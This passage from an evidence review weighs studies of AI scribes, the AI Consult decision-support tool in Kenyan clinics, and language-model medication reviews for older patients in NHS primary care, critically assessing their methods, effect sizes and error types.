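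Time in notes fell by 0.36 hours a day (0.17 to 0.55), or about 22 minutes. Work outside working hours fell by half an hour a day (0.09 to 0.90 hours), but when Afshar and Baumann left out the most extreme 3% of observations, the reduction shrank to 0.19 hours (0.00 to 0.38) and was no longer significant. They attribute the outliers to how they scaled the data to an eight-hour day. The reduction in time in notes held up in a similar check. UW Health's press release *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being* claims 30 minutes less documentation a day, which matches the after-hours figure before outliers were removed rather than the 22 minutes in notes.

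The trial included only clinicians who were willing to use the scribe, so the effect would probably be smaller in an organisation that gave it to all its clinicians.

### Larger studies without randomisation

A study at five US academic health systems followed about 1,800 clinicians who adopted an AI scribe and 6,770 who didn't, for more than two years. The researchers subtracted the change among non-adopters from the change among adopters. Mass General Brigham, a hospital group that co-led the study, reports in *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* that adopters' documentation time fell by 16 minutes a day (10%) and their total time in the record by 13 minutes (3%), relative to non-adopters. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, a review, gives intervals of 13.7 to 18.3 minutes and 9.1 to 17.7 minutes for these reductions, measured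 per eight scheduled hours.

The unit for reporting time saved is easy to get wrong. *Ambient artificial intelligence scribes reduce clinician documentation time by 16 minutes* (Shroff, 2026) reports a saving of 16 minutes per visit. At that rate, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would save more than five hours, which seems implausible.

Adopters saw half an extra patient a week, and their after-hours work did not change significantly compared with the other group's. Only 32% of adopters used the scribe in more than half of visits. These frequent users had three times the reduction in documentation time, but the saving may partly explain the heavy use, because clinicians who find that a scribe saves them time have good reason to use it more. Managers who push everyone towards heavy use may therefore not get the same reduction.

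Preiksaitis and colleagues studied 10,344 visits to Stanford's emergency department between February 2025 and March 2026. Using a scribe was associated with 73 fewer seconds of documentation per visit during the shift (64 to 81), a 28% reduction. They calculate that this comes to 24 minutes per shift if a doctor uses the scribe for all 20 patients. Doctors used it in 18.2% of visits, which works out at a little over four minutes per shift.

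Doctors also chose which visits to use the scribe for. Patients in the scribe visits were less seriously ill, and 30% of these visits were by video, compared with 10% of the others. The researchers adjusted for such differences, but doctors might still have picked patients whose notes would be quick to write anyway.

To test for this, they shuffled the "scribe" labels at random among each doctor's visits, and the effect disappeared. This makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out the possibility that doctors used the scribe for easier patients, because shuffling would remove that effect too. Better evidence against selection is that time on unrelated tasks, such as entering orders, hardly differed between visits with and without the scribe.

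### Whether the savings already include checking

Activity logs count typed corrections but can miss silent reading, so these figures include some of the checking but perhaps not all of it. Some of the work may also move to after the shift. At Stanford, after-shift documentation rose by 9 seconds a visit (3 to 15), and Preiksaitis and colleagues suggest that doctors may have been making their final edits then. Total record time fell by 57 seconds, compared with 73 for documentation during the shift.

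UCLA's time-in-note figure combines the time doctors spend writing notes with the time they spend checking them. It is also impossible to tell from a log whether a doctor checked a draft properly, so a doctor who signs every draft unread will record the largest reduction in time.

The 11 minutes the GP loses in the example day are therefore best explained by asking the GP to spend a minute longer checking each note than the doctors in these studies did. Some organisations may decide to ask for this extra checking, given how many drafts contain errors.

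### Why pilots report larger gains

Pilots with no control group often report larger effects. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, a study of 263 clinicians in six US health systems, found that the share with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days. HealthDay's *Ambient artificial intelligence scribe linked to reduction in burnout* reports that after-hours documentation also fell by 0.90 hours. JUCM, an urgent care journal, reports that surveyed burnout at Mass General Brigham fell from 50.6% to 29.4% in six weeks.

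A pilot without a control group can overstate the time an AI scribe saves, because it counts every improvement that happens while the scribe is in use. UCLA's trial found that Nabla saved 23 seconds a note, but without a control group the figure would have been 41. Clinicians may also volunteer when their paperwork is at its worst, and some of their workloads would have eased without the scribe.

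Self-reports can also overstate the time saved. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (Harvey, Morita and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-month pilot with 79 clinicians in Hawaii. The number who said they spent eight or more hours a week on records outside clinic hours fell from 25 before the pilot to 6 afterwards. But the activity log showed after-hours charting falling by only 3.6 minutes a day, a change small enough to be chance. The log analysis covered only the 45 heaviest users, who should have gained the most. Clinicians' ratings of the mental demand of writing notes also fell, from 12.3 to 6.6 out of 20, so they did feel relief, even if they overestimated the hours saved.

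A simulation can also exaggerate the benefit if it measures only documentation time. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, a study of acted primary care visits, AI scribes cut documentation time by 69% but did not significantly change the length of the whole visit.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) combined 23 studies in *Application of artificial intelligence tools and clinical documentation burden*. None was a randomised trial, and 11 were simple before-and-after comparisons. Because the studies used different scales, the team standardised each difference by dividing it by the spread of scores. The standardised difference in workload and burnout was −0.71 (−0.93 to −0.49) across 14 studies, by convention a moderate improvement. The standardised difference in documentation time was −0.72 (−0.99 to −0.45) across 17 studies where clinicians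 edited the drafts.

Zhao and colleagues rate the quality of these studies as generally low. The median study had 40 participants, and the pattern of results for time suggests that small studies with disappointing findings may have gone unpublished. They also convert the −0.71 into 72% lower odds of burnout by applying a formula to a mixture of workload, frustration and burnout scales, so the 72% is not a count of doctors who recovered.

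The time saving was the same size in studies with and without a control group, so missing control groups can't fully explain the large effects. But clinicians in the controlled studies weren't properly randomised, so volunteering could have inflated the results of both kinds of study. A later review, *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, estimates a standardised difference in time of only −0.24 (interval −1.10 to +0.61), which is consistent with a scribe saving a lot of time or adding some. For burnout, the review's predicted range of effects in a new setting includes no improvement.

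Pilots probably overstate time savings more than relief from exhaustion. In the Wisconsin trial, the share of practitioners with high work exhaustion fell from 56.1% to 35.4%, about as far as in the Mass General Brigham surveys. Few organisations can train everyone in the same week, so they can choose at random who starts first, as UW Health did. Comparing the logs of everyone in each group, including people who hardly use the scribe, gives a better estimate than a pilot at little extra cost.

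### Home visits and older patients

Few results come from geriatrics, palliative care, nursing or home visits. Most participants in Zhao and colleagues' studies were doctors in outpatient clinics, and the main results of both randomised trials are averages over patients of all ages.

Patterson, Kovacs and Lees (2025), in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, tested an AI scribe on palliative care visits, including home visits, in Halifax, Nova Scotia. Two trainee doctors timed themselves writing up each visit twice, once by editing an AI draft and once by dictating a letter. One was significantly faster with the scribe, but the other, who was already quicker at paperwork, was not.

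The comparison covers 17 visits by two doctors and includes editing time. It leaves out each doctor's first successful draft, which they edited for more than an hour before giving up. Including those two visits would have made the scribe's results worse. In two other visits the scribe failed for technical reasons, and in one the doctor stopped using it for hygiene reasons. Two doctors' experience is too little to predict how a scribe would affect workload across a home-care service, but it does suggest allowing extra time at the start.

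Savings might be smaller, as a share of the work, for patients like Mrs Pryce, because much of the extra work for a complicated patient seems to lie outside the note, perhaps in reading old results and placing orders, where a scribe that only drafts notes doesn't help. In the Stanford data, each additional diagnosis was associated with about 26 more seconds of documentation during the shift but 88 more seconds in the record overall, and age showed a similar pattern. Patients who came by ambulance made up 3.7% of the scribe visits but 8.1% of the others, so the 73-second saving is weak evidence of how much time a scribe would save with the frailest arrivals.

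### Does less burnout make care safer?

The two trials measured the effect of scribes on doctors' exhaustion, and scribes probably do reduce it, at least among willing users over a few months. UCLA Health's announcement lists more medical errors among the consequences of burnout, but neither trial tested whether the patients of less exhausted doctors came to less harm.

Ekstrom (2026), in *Beyond Time Saved*, notes that burnout correlates with the number of errors doctors report making. But a doctor may burn out because she has made a serious mistake, and a short-staffed clinic can cause both exhaustion and errors. A burned-out doctor may also judge her own work more harshly. The correlation therefore can't show how many errors would be prevented by reducing burnout.

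If tired doctors make more mistakes, a scribe that reduces tiredness could prevent some of them, but it also introduces mistakes of its own. Doctors in the UCLA trial reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally" with both products, most commonly omissions and wrong pronouns, and the researchers recorded one mild adverse event. With a scribe, Mrs Pryce's GP might be less tired at the end of the day and more likely to ask about over-the-counter painkillers, but she might also sign a draft that leaves out the ibuprofen. No one has measured whether scribes prevent more mistakes than they introduce.

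Most published evaluations could not have detected a difference in patient outcomes. Of six that Ekstrom examined, five collected no outcomes from individual patients, and the sixth had only limited patient data. A direct test would be to randomly assign clinicians to work with or without AI, then count wrong prescriptions, missed tests and unplanned admissions among their patients. Serious harm is rare enough that such a trial would probably need far more than the 238 physicians at UCLA.

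## Testing advice given during consultations

Researchers have come closer to measuring patient outcomes in studies of AI advice than in studies of AI notes. This work has mainly taken place in African primary care clinics, where health workers often see patients of every age with no senior colleague to ask.

Studies of advice given during consultations usually compare clinicians who have the software with clinicians who don't. Randomly assigning individual patients works less well, because clinicians can apply what they learn from the advice to patients in the comparison group. Choosing which outcomes to measure is harder than choosing whom to compare. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) explains that researchers can attribute some outcomes to the software more easily, but more important outcomes, such as deaths, have many other causes. A wrong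 diagnosis is easier to trace to the advice but may not harm the patient.

### How AI Consult works

Penda Health runs a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, staffed mostly by clinical officers, who train for three years and then spend a year as supervised interns. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied AI Consult, a tool that runs OpenAI's GPT-4o inside Penda's electronic record system.

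Whenever a clinician finishes typing in one of five parts of the record (the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines) and moves to another, the software automatically sends the model the record so far and a summary of relevant guidelines. A green tick means no concerns, and a yellow bell means moderate concerns that the clinician can choose to read. A red alert opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, though they can still leave the plan unchanged.

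Penda arrived at this design through trial and error. An earlier version gave advice only when clinicians requested it, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. Penda also tried running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then clinicians had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Early red alerts about gaps in the patient's history appeared so often that Penda loosened the rule.

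### Fewer errors in the Penda study

From January 30 to April 18, 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. For the rest, the software logged alerts that nobody saw. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits in total, although their two groups add up to 39,579.

The error rates come from a much smaller random sample of 5,666 visits. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, read the records without knowing which clinicians had the tool or what the study was about. They scored each visit from 1 to 5 on four aspects of care, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a clinically meaningful error. The main results use only visits from March 1 onwards. The table gives the relative reduction in errors, with 95% confidence intervals. The last column gives the number needed to treat, which here means the number of visits with the tool per error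 avoided.

| Type of error | Reduction from March 1 | Reduction in the first month | Number needed to treat, from March 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) | 16.7% (4.5 to 27.3) | 11.3 |
| Tests | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) | 13.8% (2.7 to 23.6) | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) | 6.4% (−5.6 to 17.1) | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) | 4.3% (−3.0 to 11.1) | 13.9 |

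When two physicians rated the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error was only 0.22 to 0.29 after correction for chance. The raters didn't know who had the tool, so inconsistent ratings would tend to hide a real difference rather than create one. But the low agreement makes the underlying error rate uncertain, and so also the number needed to treat, which depends on that rate.

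A more serious problem is that the raters saw only what clinicians had written. AI Consult encourages fuller notes, and by the end of the study the typical note was 600 characters long in the AI group and 490 in the other. If a clinician asked the same questions as before but wrote down more of the answers, raters would have counted fewer errors in history-taking, the category with the largest improvement.

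OpenAI sells the model tested in the study. It also paid for the study, helped analyse and report it, and selected the physician raters. Seven of the 18 authors list OpenAI as their affiliation. Blinding limits how far the choice of raters could have favoured the AI group, but the result still needs confirmation by researchers with less at stake.

### How much of the effect came from management

In the first weeks, 35% to 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, whether or not the clinician could see the alerts. Penda sped up the software's slow responses and in March began what Korom and colleagues call active deployment. Some staff in each clinic promoted the tool and coached their coworkers. Managers told each clinician in the AI group how often they left red alerts unresolved and how they ranked against their peers. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell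 to 20% in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the other group.

The 16% reduction is therefore the combined effect of the software and a management campaign, and Korom and colleagues describe no equivalent coaching for the comparison group. An organisation that installs such a tool without a similar campaign should probably expect results closer to those of the first month.

Patients in the AI group also spent longer with the clinician, a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 in the other group. Over 20 patients, that difference would add more than an hour, about three times what the AI scribe saved per day in the Wisconsin trial.

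Penda telephoned patients eight days after the visit. In the AI group, 3.8% did not feel better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Only about 39% of patients answered, and how they felt was a poor guide to whether their treatment was right. Patients whose clinicians prescribed inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because they had received the medicines they wanted.

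### A trial of patient outcomes

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of AI Consult at 16 Penda clinics. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes it as one of the first randomised trials anywhere to test whether generative AI improves patient outcomes. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the trial's design or analysis.

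The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. Their main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which meant returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, or suffering a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Kenyan family physicians judged each case without knowing which group the patient was in.

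Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77, interval 0.55 to 1.08), but this difference was not statistically significant. The raw and adjusted results probably differ in direction because the two groups had a different mix of clinics, with one clinic supplying 23% of the AI group's patients and 9% of the control group's.

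The best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. The researchers planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. A benefit that large now looks unlikely, but the trial was too small to detect a modest one.

The physicians reviewed 2,000 of the records, and the odds of a better rating for diagnoses and treatment plans were about 1.7 times as high in the AI group as in the other group. But clinicians in the two groups were about equally likely to use antibiotics correctly, to diagnose high blood pressure and to start treating it.

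One possible reason is that clinicians didn't follow much of the advice. The trial offered no incentives to use it, and in a review of 1,000 red alerts, clinicians fully followed 19.5%, partly followed 57.3% and ignored the rest. The physicians considered 92% of these alerts mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and about 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The typical consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups, so the extra time in the earlier study may have been due as much to the coaching as to the software.

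### When the advice is harmful

An earlier version of the tool had worse results in a separate study, either because its advice was worse or because the reviewers were stricter. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 records from 16 Kenyan clinics between July and September 2024. The advice agreed with local guidelines in 99% of cases, but it included an actively harmful recommendation in 115 encounters (7.8%), and 67 of those recommendations appeared in the final record.

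*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) reports from the same study that clinicians wholly or partly adopted the harmful advice in 59% of these cases. The most common problems were unsuitable medicines (46.2%) and failure to mention a critical possible diagnosis (31.6%). Follow-up found no resulting adverse outcomes. This is reassuring, but the sample is small. By the rule of three used for note audits, finding no harm in 67 cases is compatible with a true rate of harm of up to about 4.5%.

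In the same records, the tool also helped clinicians remove all the risk in their first notes in 118 encounters. It so removed more risk than it added, but by a much narrower margin than one would expect from 99% agreement with guidelines.

Penda's own quality team had audited 100 early cases and rated none of the advice harmful. If the true rate of harmful advice had been 7.8%, the chance of that result would have been less than one in a thousand. Either the reviewers applied different standards or the advice had changed.

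### Better records or better care?

A study in Nigeria suggests that a language model's advice can make a record look better without improving the care much. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) followed 660 patients at two clinics in Kano for *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, a working paper that has not been peer reviewed. Health workers with a three-year diploma saw each patient, wrote a care plan, read the model's comments and revised the plan. A physician then examined and treated the same patient, so nobody's treatment depended on the AI. Afterwards, the physician rated both versions of the plan without being told which was which.

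The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients after receiving the AI's advice, and reported that it helped them provide better care in 95% of cases. But the physicians found errors in 64% of the original plans and about 63% of the revised ones.

For 59 of the patients, academic physicians who had never met them also rated the plans. They found errors in 63% of the original plans and 48% of the revised plans. In the same 59 cases, the physicians who had examined the patients saw an improvement of only 3.6 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

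The academics may have been right. They had more training, and much of the disagreement seems to have concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the AI recommended more care. A doctor treating a fever may undervalue treatment that prevents a stroke in ten years. But the treating doctors knew things about these patients that were not in the notes, and they may have had good reason to doubt that the extra treatment would work.

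Laboratory tests provided a check on the AI's advice that didn't depend on anyone's opinion. With the advice, the health workers ordered 27 more anaemia tests, only one of which was positive. They also dropped 31 malaria tests, 30 of which were negative. Overall, the advice did not significantly increase the number of true cases they detected.

The health workers also did not filter out much of the bad advice. About 53% of the AI's recommendations would have brought the plan closer to the physician's, compared with 58% of those the health workers followed. Experiments with deliberately wrong advice test this kind of judgement more directly.

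The raters in the Penda study were in the same position as the Nigerian academics, so some of the 16% reduction in diagnostic errors may reflect better records. In the Kenyan trial, physicians preferred the AI group's records, but that group's patients did not clearly do better. This result is consistent with that explanation, but also with a small benefit that the trial missed.

### One error in 18 visits, or one in 63

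Even if the 16% is entirely real, a clinic elsewhere can't assume it will avoid one diagnostic error in every 18 visits. If *b* is the error rate without the tool and *r* is the relative reduction, then

number needed to treat = 1 / (*b* × *r*)

Penda's figure of one error avoided per 18.1 visits is an absolute reduction of 5.5 percentage points. Because the relative reduction was 16%, the error rate without the tool was about 35%. If Mrs Pryce's GP practice made diagnostic errors in 10% of visits by the same standard, the same relative reduction would be 1.6 points, or one error avoided in about 63 visits. Based on the Penda study's confidence interval, that number could be between 41 and 145 visits.

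This calculation may still overstate the tool's benefit, because the 16% is a net figure, the errors that the tool prevented minus any that it introduced. When clinicians are better, the tool has fewer errors to prevent but may introduce just as many.

Suppose the tool adds a new error in 2% of visits. This figure is hypothetical, and nobody has measured the real one for an English GP practice. To achieve a net gain of 5.5 points at Penda, the tool would have to prevent errors in 7.5% of visits, which is about 22% of the errors clinicians would otherwise make. In a practice with a 10% error rate, preventing 22% of errors would lower the rate by 2.2 points, but the new errors would raise it by 2.0. The practice would avoid a net one error in roughly 500 visits, and its staff would have to spend time reading alerts. Before buying such a tool, an organisation should estimate its own error rate,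 and in any trial it should count new errors separately from prevented ones.

Avoiding an error does not always prevent harm. If one diagnostic error in 20 harmed a patient, and the avoided errors were as likely to cause harm as any others, even Penda's clinics would need about 360 visits to prevent one case of harm.

### Patients with several illnesses

These studies provide little evidence about patients like Mrs Pryce. Half the patients in the Penda study were under about 21, and the study excluded visits to Penda's high blood pressure programme. Only 136 of the 9,347 patients in the trial's main analysis (1.5%) were over 55. At the trial's overall failure rate, that group would have had about three treatment failures, far too few to show whether the tool helped them. The trial also excluded people who couldn't consent because of impaired mental capacity, which would rule out many people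 with more advanced dementia than hers. In Nigeria, 72% of the patients were between 15 and 45.

Other research also tends to select simpler patients. Sivanathan and colleagues, who focus mainly on AI that assesses patients without a clinician, describe a large evaluation of an autonomous primary care system that included only encounters about a single clinical issue. They also cite a review of 4,609 studies of language models in medicine that found only 19 prospective randomised trials with real-world data. Evidence closer to hospitals' own work comes from a prospective evaluation of a language-model system in an emergency department, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026 and cited by *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026).

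It is hard to predict whether older patients would benefit more or less than younger ones. Their care involves more chances for error, so a tool might have more errors to catch. At Penda, the reduction in diagnostic errors was about twice as large in visits where the software raised a red alert about the diagnosis. But a patient with several illnesses could also trigger many alerts, some of them conflicting.

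The advice also depends on the record. Suppose Mrs Pryce's record doesn't show that the hospital's increase in her water tablet dose never reached her pill box, or that she takes ibuprofen. Her GP types that she is more breathless, and the software suggests a higher dose. A physician who rated the visit from the notes would probably approve, because the suggestion is sensible given the record. A study could find the missing information by sending a second clinician to see her and look in the pill box.

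A trial in older people might not have to be enormous. Agweyu and colleagues cite calculations that a trial like theirs in Kenya would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in hospital admissions and deaths, because fewer than 0.4% of their patients had either. Frail patients are admitted much more often. If 15% of them had an unplanned admission within three months, and the tool cut that by 15% in relative terms, a trial would need about 11,000 patients, slightly more than the Kenyan trial enrolled, to have an 80% chance of detecting the reduction. This estimate makes the same allowance as the Kenyan trial for similarities among each clinician's patients.

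## Checking AI medication reviews for older patients

The consultation studies included few older people, but researchers have tested AI medication reviews on the records of patients much more like Mrs Pryce. A full medication review looks for wrong doses, clashes and medicines that no longer have a purpose, and also checks whether the patient needs something they aren't getting.

The problems a reviewer can find depend on the information available. *A Narrative Review of Medication Optimisation in Older Adults with Polypharmacy* (Aro, Wojszel and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of review. The simplest uses only the medication history. The next adds either the patient's own account or clinical records and test results, and the fullest combines all of these with an in-depth interview. A reviewer would probably discover Mrs Pryce's unrecorded ibuprofen only by talking to her or her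 daughter.

### Why old age makes reviews harder

Eleven medicines make 55 possible pairs, and adding the ibuprofen makes 66. Most pairs are harmless, and doctors prescribe some risky ones on purpose. Suppose Mrs Pryce takes spironolactone and ramipril, a common medicine for heart failure. Each can raise her blood potassium, and together they can raise it dangerously. Doctors often prescribe both because they help the heart, and order regular blood tests. Before deciding to stop either medicine, the reviewer needs to check whether she is having those tests.

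The kidneys remove many medicines from the body and usually work less well with age. A dose that suited Mrs Pryce at 70 could build up in her blood at 84, even though nobody has changed the prescription.

Some medicines for bladder problems, depression and allergies block acetylcholine, a chemical that nerves use to send signals. Their combined effect, called the anticholinergic burden, can cause confusion, constipation and difficulty passing urine. In someone with early dementia, a doctor could easily blame the disease for the extra confusion. A doctor who mistakes a side effect for a new illness may also prescribe another medicine to treat it, adding to the patient's list. Several scales add up the burden, but Aro and colleagues note that they differ and have no universally accepted thresholds.

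Deprescribing means reducing or stopping a medicine, under supervision, when its likely harms outweigh its benefits or it no longer fits what the patient wants. Doctors have to lower some doses gradually to avoid withdrawal symptoms, and check whether the original problem returns. They may not know why a colleague started the medicine.

Near the end of life, the aim of treatment often shifts from preventing disease to relieving symptoms. *Comparative Evaluation of STOPPFrail and STOPP Criteria for Detecting Potentially Inappropriate Medications* explains that preventive treatment may offer little to patients who are likely to die before it has time to help. A statin, for example, lowers cholesterol to prevent heart attacks and strokes over several years, so these patients may be taking an extra tablet for little benefit. Whether to stop the statin depends partly on the patient's wishes, which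 a medication list doesn't contain.

### Rules and computer alerts

Specialists in the care of older people have turned many of these problems into explicit rules. The *American Geriatrics Society 2023 updated AGS Beers Criteria®* (2023) list medicines that older adults should usually avoid, either altogether or if they have particular illnesses. The European equivalent, STOPP/START, also covers missing treatment. Its third version has 133 STOPP rules for medicines that may be inappropriate and 57 START rules for useful medicines that the patient isn't taking. For example, a rule could flag ibuprofen for anyone with heart failure.

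The rules are easy to program, but they leave out much of what matters about a patient. The American Academy of Family Physicians points out that the Beers list cannot distinguish the harms for frail patients from the harms and benefits for healthy ones, so doctors should treat it as a guide. Some software also needs information that its data sources lack. *Patterns of CDSS adoption in primary care* describes a German program that took patients' diagnoses and lists of dispensed medicines from health insurance records, but GPs had to enter each patient's weight and kidney function themselves.

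Clinicians who review flagged prescriptions often leave them unchanged. In *Multidisciplinary medication review during older patient hospitalization according to STOPP/START criteria*, 73.1% of 674 patients had at least one STOPP flag on admission. For the ten most common flags, a committee of clinicians initially agreed to withdraw 34.2% of the prescriptions and modify 12.4%. By discharge, staff had resolved 67.0% of these flags.

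*Reducing Potentially Inappropriate Prescriptions for Older Patients Using Computerized Decision Support Tools* reviewed 16 studies published up to early 2018, ten of them randomised trials, and found that the tools consistently reduced inappropriate prescriptions. This result is partly circular if the software's warnings are based on the same rules that researchers then use to judge the prescriptions. Patients benefit only if following the rules leads to fewer falls, bleeds or other harms.

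The European trial OPERAM came closer to testing this. It enrolled 2,008 hospital patients aged 70 or over who had at least three chronic conditions and took at least five medicines. In the intervention group, a doctor and a pharmacist reviewed each patient's medicines using software based on STOPP/START. According to *Measuring the Performance of Survival Models to Personalize Treatment Choices*, the death rate was 10% lower in that group, but the confidence interval ran from 29% lower to 13% higher.

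Many of the patients' doctors didn't act on the advice. *STOPP/START criteria for potentially inappropriate prescribing in older people* reports that doctors followed at least one recommendation for about 62% of the OPERAM patients to whom the rules applied. In SENATOR, a similar trial, they followed only about 15% of the advice. Aro and colleagues conclude from the wider literature that medication reviews improve prescribing more consistently than they reduce falls, hospital admissions or deaths. They add that many of the studies were designed mainly to detect changes in prescribing.

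### A test on NHS records

A language model can process a patient's whole record at once, so in principle it could account for circumstances that fixed rules leave out. Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025), in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, tested this on patient records from Cheshire and Merseyside, in north-west England. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025. The model read each patient's record in date order, listed any problems with the medicines, and proposed what to do about them. It had no access to drug reference books or guidelines.

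The team chose 300 patients from a database of 2.1 million adults to cover a wide range of complexity. One hundred had triggered a prescribing safety rule, such as one against giving an anti-inflammatory painkiller to someone with a peptic ulcer. Another hundred had triggered no rule but were similar in age, sex, number of medicines and contact with their GP. The last hundred had also triggered no rule, and the model had flagged half of them. The team excluded 23 patients with poor data, leaving 277. This mixture is good for finding mistakes, but it doesn't resemble a typical GP's patients.

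One clinician with expertise in medication safety, who had no part in building the system, then marked the model's work.

| Reviewer's verdict | Result from the model | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Problem needing action (206 patients) | Flagged some problem | 206 |
| | Also identified every issue correctly | 121 |
| | Also proposed a correct intervention | 71 |
| No problem needing action (71 patients) | Raised no alarm | 59 |

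The 100% in the first row means the model found at least one real issue in every patient who had one. In 57 patients it mixed real issues with false ones, and in another 28 it listed only real issues but missed at least one. Among the 121 patients whose issues it identified correctly, its proposed intervention was right for 71, partly right for 46 and wrong for 4. It also flagged issues in 12 patients who needed no change.

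The model's output was correct for 130 of 277 patients, or 46.9% (95% interval 41.1% to 52.8%). These were 59 patients for whom it rightly proposed no intervention and 71 for whom its intervention was fully correct. Those 71 were 34% of the 206 patients who had a problem. An organisation whose supplier advertises 100% sensitivity should also ask what percentage of patients with a problem receive a fully correct intervention.

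The old rules still caught problems that the model missed. The reviewer rejected 22 of the 73 rule-based flags that the team analysed, though 20 of those patients had a different problem. The reviewer agreed with the rule in 51 or 52 patients (the paper gives both numbers), and in nine of them the model missed the problem that the rule had found. An ordinary database search had already caught all nine, which is a good reason to run the rules alongside a language model.

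### Five kinds of failure

Normand and colleagues found 178 failures and sorted them into five types.

| Type of failure | Number | Example of the model's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Acting on too little information | 51 | Pause methotrexate, a specialist's drug, without consulting the specialist |
| Applying a guideline without adjusting it to the patient | 49 | Restart preventive medicines in a frail woman of 80 |
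| Misunderstanding how British health care works | 30 | Stop one of two ramipril tablets that together made up the intended dose |
| Getting facts wrong | 25 | Treat Monomil XL, a brand of heart medicine, as an opioid |
| Making a sensible change unsafely | 23 | Stop amitriptyline immediately |

Only 25 failures were factual, against 153 that concerned context, a ratio of about 6 to 1.

An 80-year-old woman had coronary heart disease, heart failure, chronic kidney disease and documented frailty. Nine months earlier, she had stopped taking aspirin, a statin and two other heart medicines. The model treated all four as missing and recommended restarting them. The reviewer judged that stopping them had been appropriate end-of-life planning, though restarting them might have been good advice for a younger, stronger patient.

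Amitriptyline is an antidepressant that doctors also prescribe for pain, and it adds to the anticholinergic burden. A 76-year-old woman with cognitive impairment and constipation was taking 10 milligrams every night. The model correctly flagged the medicine as unsuitable, but it recommended stopping at once and starting something safer, such as sertraline. The reviewer wanted the dose reduced gradually over several weeks. Ten milligrams is already a low dose, so another reviewer might have been less strict.

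A third patient, whose medicines were closer to Mrs Pryce's, had heart failure, an irregular heartbeat and low blood pressure, and took furosemide, spironolactone, amlodipine and nebivolol. The model suggested stopping nebivolol to raise the blood pressure. But nebivolol was also controlling the heartbeat, and the reviewer thought stopping amlodipine would be safer.

The 6 to 1 ratio of contextual to factual failures depends partly on how the researchers sorted them. They classed nine missed safety concerns, including missing folic acid for patients on methotrexate, as overconfidence, and four cases of stopping a medicine too abruptly as unsafe changes. Both kinds of failure could instead reflect gaps in the model's knowledge. Counting these 13 failures as factual would reduce the ratio to under 4 to 1, though contextual failures would still be more common.

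The researchers acknowledge that their instructions may also have caused some of the model's overconfidence. They told it to propose specific actions rather than a vague referral or closer monitoring, and their example of a good recommendation began "Stop verapamil immediately". The only failure that a clinician later graded as potentially severe was advice to stop verapamil immediately in a 76-year-old woman who probably needed it to control her heart rate.

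The model also had instructions to consider whether a patient was receiving palliative care, not to infer a need for treatment from frailty codes, and to remember that doctors often combine tablets to reach a dose. It still made the mistakes these instructions were meant to prevent, so buyers shouldn't assume that a supplier can fix such errors by adding another instruction.

Most of the mistakes would probably have done little damage. The clinician expected that if staff had followed the advice without checking it, there would have been no harm in 48.3% of cases, mild harm in 43.5%, moderate harm in 7.5%, and no deaths.

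### More medicines, lower scores

Normand and colleagues combined the reviewer's marks into a score from 0 to 1 for each patient, based on whether the model found the right issues and proposed the right intervention. The average fell from 0.83 for patients on up to four medicines to 0.65 for those on fifteen or more. Scores were also lower for older patients and those with more long-term conditions.

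Age had no significant separate effect once the researchers accounted for the number of medicines and conditions. Older patients usually had more of both, so the three measures overlapped heavily. The correlation between age and score was −0.25, but it shrank to −0.08 among patients with similar numbers of medicines and conditions. A fit 84-year-old on two medicines may therefore be no harder for the model than a 50-year-old on two. But 277 patients are too few to rule out a modest effect of age, and the number of medicines had no significant separate effect either. Together, the three measures explained only about 10% of the variation in scores.

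Some of the decline may come from the scoring method. The model received a full score for a patient with no problem if it flagged nothing, and such patients are probably more common among people who take few medicines.

### The reviewer saw the model's answer first

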